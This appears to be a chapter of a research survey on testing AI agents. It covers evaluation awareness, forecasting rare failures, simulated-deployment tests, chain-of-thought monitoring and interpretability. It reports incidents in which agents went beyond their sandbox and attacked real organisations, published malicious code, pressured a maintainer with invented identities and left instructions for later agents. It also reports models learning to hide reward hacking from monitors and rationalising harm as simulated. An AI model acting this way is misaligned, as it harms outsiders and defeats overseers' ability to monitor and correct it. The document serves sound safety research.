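Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 27% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share), GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a statement that it was being evaluated. The figure was 1.2% on tests for reward hacking and 0.018% in real conversations. Broader reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee its work appeared in 62% of runs on scheming tests, 76% of runs on reward hacking tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These counts leave out any awareness that the model didn't write down.

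Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. But uncertainty about whether awareness of the test affected behaviour can be enough to make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

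### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A test that finds no failures is more informative if it also measures how close the model came to failing. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

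Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from that. They gave each harmful answer a weight of p/q, where p is the original model's probability of giving it and q is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives an answer 200 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/200 of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

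The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on single answers, not on runs with hundreds of actions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises another problem. Importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing, which is harmless when the failure is a paragraph of text but dangerous when an agent has real tools. The paper's alternative is to fine-tune agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast by extrapolation.

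Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the extrapolation method that later work builds on in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a small test set, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in the test. Most of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour, so they study how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If p is the highest probability among n requests, their method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

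Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.1 for the worst request in 10,000, which is a chance of about 5%. For the worst in 100,000, the chance is about 13%. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 requests could therefore expect some requests in a larger deployment to produce the behaviour fairly often.

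Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance that it would pick the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the sample raised that chance above 50%, the average error was 14 points.

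These results are useful, but they concern older models and short answers. A model that picks the right option in a questionnaire may still act differently eight hours into a job. The researchers also drew the test and "deployment" requests from the same source, and did not study what happens when real use differs from the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts. This suggests that a forecast of rare behaviour applies only to the mix of work on which it was based.

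### Tests built from real usage

One way to get the right mix of test cases is to take them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed.

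The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically quite accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. For forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

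The simulation did less well when Williams and colleagues compared it with a simpler prediction, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, it was closer for 8. These results only partly support the idea that developers can predict how a new model will behave.

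The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method's main success was also in detecting calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulation of that release, they found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand.

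Models could hardly distinguish the simulations from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. This is probably the method's clearest advantage, because it removes much of the doubt about whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff, researchers instead had another model imitate the results of tool calls. They gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5%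 of the time, close to chance, compared with 12% when the simulation was made without these aids.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a risk that small could matter for an agent. If each action had a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing serious harm, about one in every 500 runs of 400 actions would cause some. The main study also simulated only one reply at a time, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over a night's work. Past conversations can't include tasks that people will give only to a more capable model.

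Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally lack access to private conversations, which provide the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The public data is still useful for comparing chatbots, but old chats are unlikely to reveal much about agents.

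### Rebuilding an incident after it has happened

After an incident, developers know at least one situation they should test. When Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic built simulations of several incidents. In one, a model had to find a hidden piece of data that it could reach only by going outside the systems it was allowed to touch. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. In another set of scenarios, it tested whether models doing ordinary software work would try to get out of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they run.

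| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The cybersecurity figures come from 150 runs, so they could be off by up to about eight percentage points either way by chance. Within this test, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is larger than chance would explain, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is not. Results on one scenario were also a poor guide to results on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the cybersecurity runs.

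Anthropic distrusts the absolute rates for several reasons. Its auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often real work includes an impossible task or unclear permission. The simulation may also contain signs that it is fake, such as messages supposedly from people that read as though a model wrote them. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. The same behaviour would be much worse in a model that mistook a real company for a fake one, and the test can't fully separate the two cases.

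None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated company in a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect the behaviour, which makes the eight models' results more informative. But Anthropic kept the exploits simple to measure willingness rather than skill, and agents in the real incident had more opportunities and more time.

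None of Anthropic's audits before release had warned of behaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It is now adding tests with impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns. These additions are sensible, but if a developer trains models on impossible tasks and then tests them on similar ones, scores will probably improve faster than behaviour in situations that the tests don't reproduce.

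Alignment tests on Mythos 5 showed one warning sign before release, but it was too weak to act on. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks that reward accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. The version without this practice scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the tests could not show whether it was real. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now considers it a mistake to have dropped those tasks, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

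### The AI Security Institute's July incident

Expert evaluators can also misjudge what a model will do while they are testing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave them internet access to download tools, and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to measure the models' full ability.

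On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person responsible into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of harm.

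AISI had expected the agents to use the internet for tools, not to act against people. Testers had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A configuration error led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but others acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

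The incident also shows how hard it is to estimate a rate of unsanctioned actions from results like these. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, about a quarter of its rate in Anthropic's simulated exercise. The tasks and definitions differ, so neither figure is a good estimate for the other setting, let alone for ordinary work. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

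AISI now tells evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do in that case. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. If it finds any, the track record that made open internet access seem acceptable was worse than the testers thought.

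## What an agent's reasoning and answers reveal

The quickest ways to find out why an agent did something unexpected are to read its chain of thought and to ask it. Both give an explanation in plain English, but that explanation can be incomplete or wrong. In 2026 Anthropic had to revise its account of several break-ins by Claude models because it had relied too heavily on the models' own words.

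### Why written reasoning can be informative

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. That is enough for many questions, but not for a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before. For such a calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. Anyone who reads those results can follow the calculation.

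The same applies to bad behaviour. The invoice agent could delete a failing test without writing anything about it, because this takes one obvious command. To hide a change from next month's audit, it would have to work out what the auditors check and plan several steps to avoid those checks, and it would probably need to do some of that in writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They found that models could learn to hide their intentions on harder tasks, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

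Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe both reasons for optimism but warn that neither is permanent. Further training could weaken this habit, and developers could build models that do more of their reasoning without words.

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately a model's reasoning reflects the causes of its behaviour, from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect or predict that behaviour from the reasoning. A monitor can be useful even when the reasoning is not fully faithful. If an agent writes "the tests won't check this" before taking a shortcut, a monitor can detect the shortcut even if something else caused it.

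### What the main studies found

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

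A reader who relied on Claude's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence three times in four. Such influences might be easier to detect in long agent runs, because the agent has more chances to mention them. If an agent relied on something improper at ten steps, and had an independent 25% chance of mentioning it at each, it would mention it at least once in 94% of runs. But a model that leaves something out once will probably leave it out again, so the true figure could be much lower.

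METR objected that these hints were too easy to use, because a model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to copy a hinted answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested hints that were hard to decipher, so that a model had to work through them to benefit. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. This supports the idea that written reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it, but it offers less reassurance about harmful actions that take only one step.

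Reading an agent's reasoning can also reveal much more than watching its actions alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for reward hacking by another during training on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the hacks they studied when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% with just the actions and outputs. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of 13 evaluations and found that access to the reasoning again helped substantially, and that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

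Developers can lose this advantage if they use the model's reasoning as a training signal. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for writing about reward hacking, it eventually learned to keep hacking without mentioning it. Training had rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, which was easier for the model to produce than to stop hacking.

This can also happen by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that configuration errors had caused some training runs to reward or penalise models' chains of thought. The company tries hard to avoid doing so because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Anthropic had also found Claude Mythos Preview piling on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, which can make a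 model's answers look more candid without making them more informative. After finding this and other signs of reward hacking, the company rolled back three days of training.

In most of these studies, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the hint or knew which shortcut to expect. After a real incident, investigators have to work out from the transcript what influenced the agent, and the agent's own explanation may be the most persuasive part of that transcript.

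### Four break-ins and two explanations

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, although it relied partly on Claude to recognise such incidents.

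All four incidents occurred in exercises that the same outside company had built. Each exercise asked a model to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's computers. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning mostly described the target | How the run ended |
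|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's computer after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
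| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic first blamed the test setup for its models' attacks on real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concluded that the models attacked these systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models were following instructions in a situation that Anthropic and its partner had described wrongly.

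Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. It wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", and then that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. In the same passage, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Its reasons included the 2026 system date and genuine security certificates that it did not recognise. When outside scanners installed its software, it took them to be scripted actors.

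By the end of August, Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, went further, saying the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It still thought that sealing the exercises off from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

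In the revision, Anthropic also changed its view of the research model's decision to stop. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model rarely stopped, so its restraint may have been partly luck. In July, the decision had seemed a sign that newer models might behave better.

### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell that the internet was real. Researchers showed each output from the run on its own to separate instances of the model, without the earlier transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three actions, or about 1%. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question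 for the other 27%.

The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model had no reason to comment on every output. They also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Cybersecurity exercises imitate real systems on purpose, so a model that knows it is in one should give less weight to realistic details.

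Still, enough evidence should have overcome even a strong initial belief that the internet was simulated. Suppose the model began with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it was simulated, and that each new output was twice as likely if the internet was real. Ten independent outputs would make the odds about even, since 2^10 is 1,024. The actual outputs weren't independent, because one very good imitation could explain many of them at once. But the run contained nearly 1,900 actions, and Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. At one stage it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require.

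The research model ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real. Separate instances of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while in its own reasoning the model judged that 31% did. When researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation. More reasoning gave investigators more to read, but it didn't reliably lead the model to the right answer.

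### Rerunning the decision

A transcript shows what a model wrote before it acted, but not whether it would have acted differently if it had written or seen something else. Resampling tests this by rerunning the model many times from just before a decision, with and without one change to the transcript. The estimated effect of the change is the share of edited runs in which the model takes the action, minus the share of unedited runs in which it does.

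Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. Some replays contained extra signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, and others contained signs that it was fake. Another model simulated the results of later actions, so the replays affected no real systems.

| Evidence shown to Mythos 5 | Replays whose reasoning said the target might be real | Replays in which it acted outside its sandbox |
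|---|---|---|
| Signs of a simulation added | Almost none | About 45% |
| Original evidence | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system added | About 88% | About 45% |

The evidence greatly changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change what it did. An overseer reading a replay with the stronger evidence might have thought the model was growing cautious, when it was about as likely to go ahead. At an earlier decision point, before any harmful action, the added evidence also had no clear effect on behaviour.

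In replays where researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the software by the original route. In 22% of them, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. This counts against the idea that the model was indifferent to harming real people. But it also suggests the model needed near certainty before it would stop, when even a 10% chance of attacking a stranger's computer should be more than enough reason to.

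Written reasoning sometimes controlled what a model did next. The research model backed off in every replay when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its target was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the share of replays in which it backed off from 5.5% to 14%. That increase may be chance, but it might also mean that inserting any text affects the result. These results do not prove that the model's own statements have as much influence as inserted ones.

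Resampling has other limits. The edited evidence and simulated results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The replays also start late in the run, so they can't show how often a fresh run would reach the same point. The model's earlier harmful actions are still in the transcript and may encourage it to continue, as Anthropic's reminder experiment suggested.

Small samples can also hide real effects. If researchers ran 100 replays with each kind of evidence and the model acted in 45 of each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 14 percentage points either way, so a real fall from 45% to 35% could easily go unnoticed. Researchers also can't read tens of thousands of replies by hand, so Anthropic used language models to grade most of them. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, because a grading error will often affect both conditions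 equally.

### Asking the model what it is doing

Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question and see how the model answers. Direct questions can reveal what a model didn't volunteer, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted swapping a data file only after the project lead asked about it. But the Claude incidents show how much an answer can depend on when and how someone asks.

When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan. Some 180 actions later, still long before the first context compaction, the share had fallen to around 15%, although the model had seen much more of the real internet by then. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had knowingly risked harm at the start and that its later view was biased by what it had already done.

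These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. When researchers asked a similar question at the end of replays from just before the commitment, the agent acknowledged a possible impact in only 10% of answers. Adding signs that the situation was real raised this to 17%, with wide margins of error. The gap between 10% and 88% could come from the wording of the question, differences between the replays and the original run, or a real change in the agent within a few actions.

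The share of answers acknowledging harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, though most of the private answers still acknowledged none. The model may have been withholding acknowledgements from its operators, or the offer of a private note may have led it to search harder for harm by implying that there was something to confess.

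When the model admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. The question had given it no new evidence about the target, but had made the higher estimate harder to reconcile with continuing.

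The research model's answers about its own future behaviour were similarly unreliable. Researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Such answers provide little protection for real companies if the model itself judges whether a target is real.

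This model readily admitted at least partial bias whenever researchers accused it of explaining away inconvenient evidence. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also nearly always admitted bias when researchers asked them about the incident transcripts, while Mythos 5 did so only about 23% of the time at the key point in its own run. Anthropic finds the newer models' answers reassuring. But the question to the research model practically gave it the answer, and a model that agreed with every accusation would also admit bias 100% of the time. Researchers could check this by making the same accusation about transcripts in which the reasoning was sound.

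### When the stated reason was the right one

Opus 4.7's explanation of its own behaviour was more useful. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that it had reached a real website. When questioned later, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the company's system 75% of the time. If this explanation was right, more evidence that the company existed should have had little effect on its behaviour, while evidence about permission should have had a large effect.

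An overseer who read Opus 4.7's chain of thought could have told which warning was likely to work, and the replays bore this out. The model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the share fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read, without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

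The model's reasoning would not have shown an overseer that it had good grounds for its claim. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether the permission covered a real company, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the permission did not. In replays of key moments, it raised ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of cases. The assumption influenced the model's behaviour, but the model had never checked whether it was true.

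Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 in less depth. None of that model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, so belief in a simulation would not explain all four incidents. 87% of the reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise, and about 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to outsiders. Anthropic considers this incident the least worrying, mainly because the model repeatedly tried to give up.

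### What outside investigators have added

The UK AI Security Institute's July incident gave outsiders a separate chance to study Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The researchers later rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, watched what the model did, and asked it about the scope of its task.

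In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report results similar to Anthropic's. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

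That second finding is hard to explain as a simple mistake about the environment, but it doesn't show that the model had the harm in mind when it attacked. The question itself may have prompted the model to consider the harm, and a model can describe consequences well when asked without taking them into account otherwise.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This seems right if the model had poor reasons for thinking so, since it could reach the same conclusion in the real world. The recommendation is less clearly right if the simulation is obvious, because someone who shoots at people in a video game isn't showing a willingness to do it in the street. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the model had good reason to think it was in a simulation.

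The two organisations also looked at newer models, which behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the organisations disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement.

METR's independent investigation should provide a more direct check on Anthropic's account of the four incidents. The September agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR produced in October, is a separate and much more limited piece of work. It relied solely on Anthropic's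 internal report from August, without the access promised for the investigation.

### Sincere error, biased reasoning or concealment

Mythos 5 may have sincerely mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Its instructions supported this mistake, and it stopped pursuing its original plan once researchers told it plainly that the host was real. Its training may also have encouraged the mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

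Sincere error explains the beginning of the run better than the rest. A model that was only mistaken should become more cautious as its doubts grow, but Mythos 5 continued at about the same rate when it said in 88% of replays that the target might be real. It also became more certain that it was in a simulation when asked to justify continuing. Biased reasoning would produce this pattern, because the model's conclusion would follow from what it was already doing.

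Evidence of biased reasoning also appears in other settings. Anthropic's classifiers flagged milder forms in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes for several models. In Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the most common kind was an argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation (42%), while claims that the situation wasn't real made up only 0.5%. In a separate evaluation with 12 scenarios, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with less than 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause, and the rate of the milder forms did not rise during training.

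Concealment would mean that the model knew or strongly suspected that the internet was real, and misrepresented this to whoever might be reading. The answers in supposedly private notes and some readings of the model's internal activity are weak evidence of this. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the model had done, and no sign in the model's reasoning that it was aware of being misleading. The lack of signs in its reasoning is only weak evidence against concealment, because a model that was successfully hiding its knowledge wouldn't write about it.

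Biased reasoning is the best-supported explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, and the evidence that the model was willing to act despite doubt seems stronger than the evidence for any account of what it believed. The model may also have had no settled belief and based each answer on the text in front of it. In that case, two contradictory answers would show that it is inconsistent, but not that it is hiding the truth.

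The right fix depends on the explanation. Clear instructions about what is real and what is off limits should prevent many sincere errors. Training looks more promising for biased reasoning. When Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 from a mid-training checkpoint with more exercises that teach appropriate limits, its average bias score was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Concealment would be harder to fix, because training a model until it stops writing suspicious things could make it better at hiding them.

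## What the inside of a model reveals

Mythos 5's written reasoning and answers could not settle whether it knew it was attacking real systems, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. A developer can also record every number the model computes as it produces the text. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers mean.

### Activations, features and probes

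A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. Researchers call the list at a given token and layer an activation. When the invoice agent has just read that a test failed, the activation may hold information about the file, the kind of error and what the agent will do next.

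A feature is a pattern in the numbers in an activation that corresponds to a concept, such as "this code has a bug". In the simplest case, it is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. For example, an activation of (2, −1, 3) with weights of (0.5, 1, 1) gives a score of 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

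A probe is a small classifier, typically trained on a model's activations. To get a warning before the agent deletes a test, a developer could collect activations from just before past deletions and from other moments, then fit weights that separate the two groups. Probes take little compute, but someone has to choose the concept in advance, and a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If most deletions came soon after the word "failed", the probe may only be detecting that word. A probe may also recover information the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

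Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without listing concepts in advance. They train a network to learn a large dictionary and rebuild each activation from a few of its entries. They then read the texts in which an entry is active to work out what it represents.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied this test to a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to have planned "rabbit" as the final rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers shifted the activation at the line break from rabbit towards mouse, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the model was using the plan, although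 the change worked only about half the time and some of the new lines made little sense.

### What a useful warning would require

A reading can predict that the invoice agent will delete a test only if the decision is present in the activations before the agent acts, in a place where the tool looks. The tool must also distinguish deciding to delete the test from considering it, because a careful agent may think of the option and reject it. Finally, the link between the reading and the action must hold in tonight's run, not just in the runs developers used to build the tool.

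Even a very accurate tool could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a warning only triggers a closer look, but not if it stops the agent's work.

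Auditors can find a hidden aim only if it exists in the model as something lasting. A model that cuts corners only when a task turns out to be impossible may have no such aim to find beforehand. Auditors would also have to recognise the aim without already knowing what it was, and check that it affects behaviour, since a model can represent deception simply because it is reading a novel about a con man.

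### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation from one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.
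4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reproduction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Both new copies first train on summaries of ordinary text, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared error of the reconstruction and V is the error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

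The process doesn't reward the verbaliser for producing accurate or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

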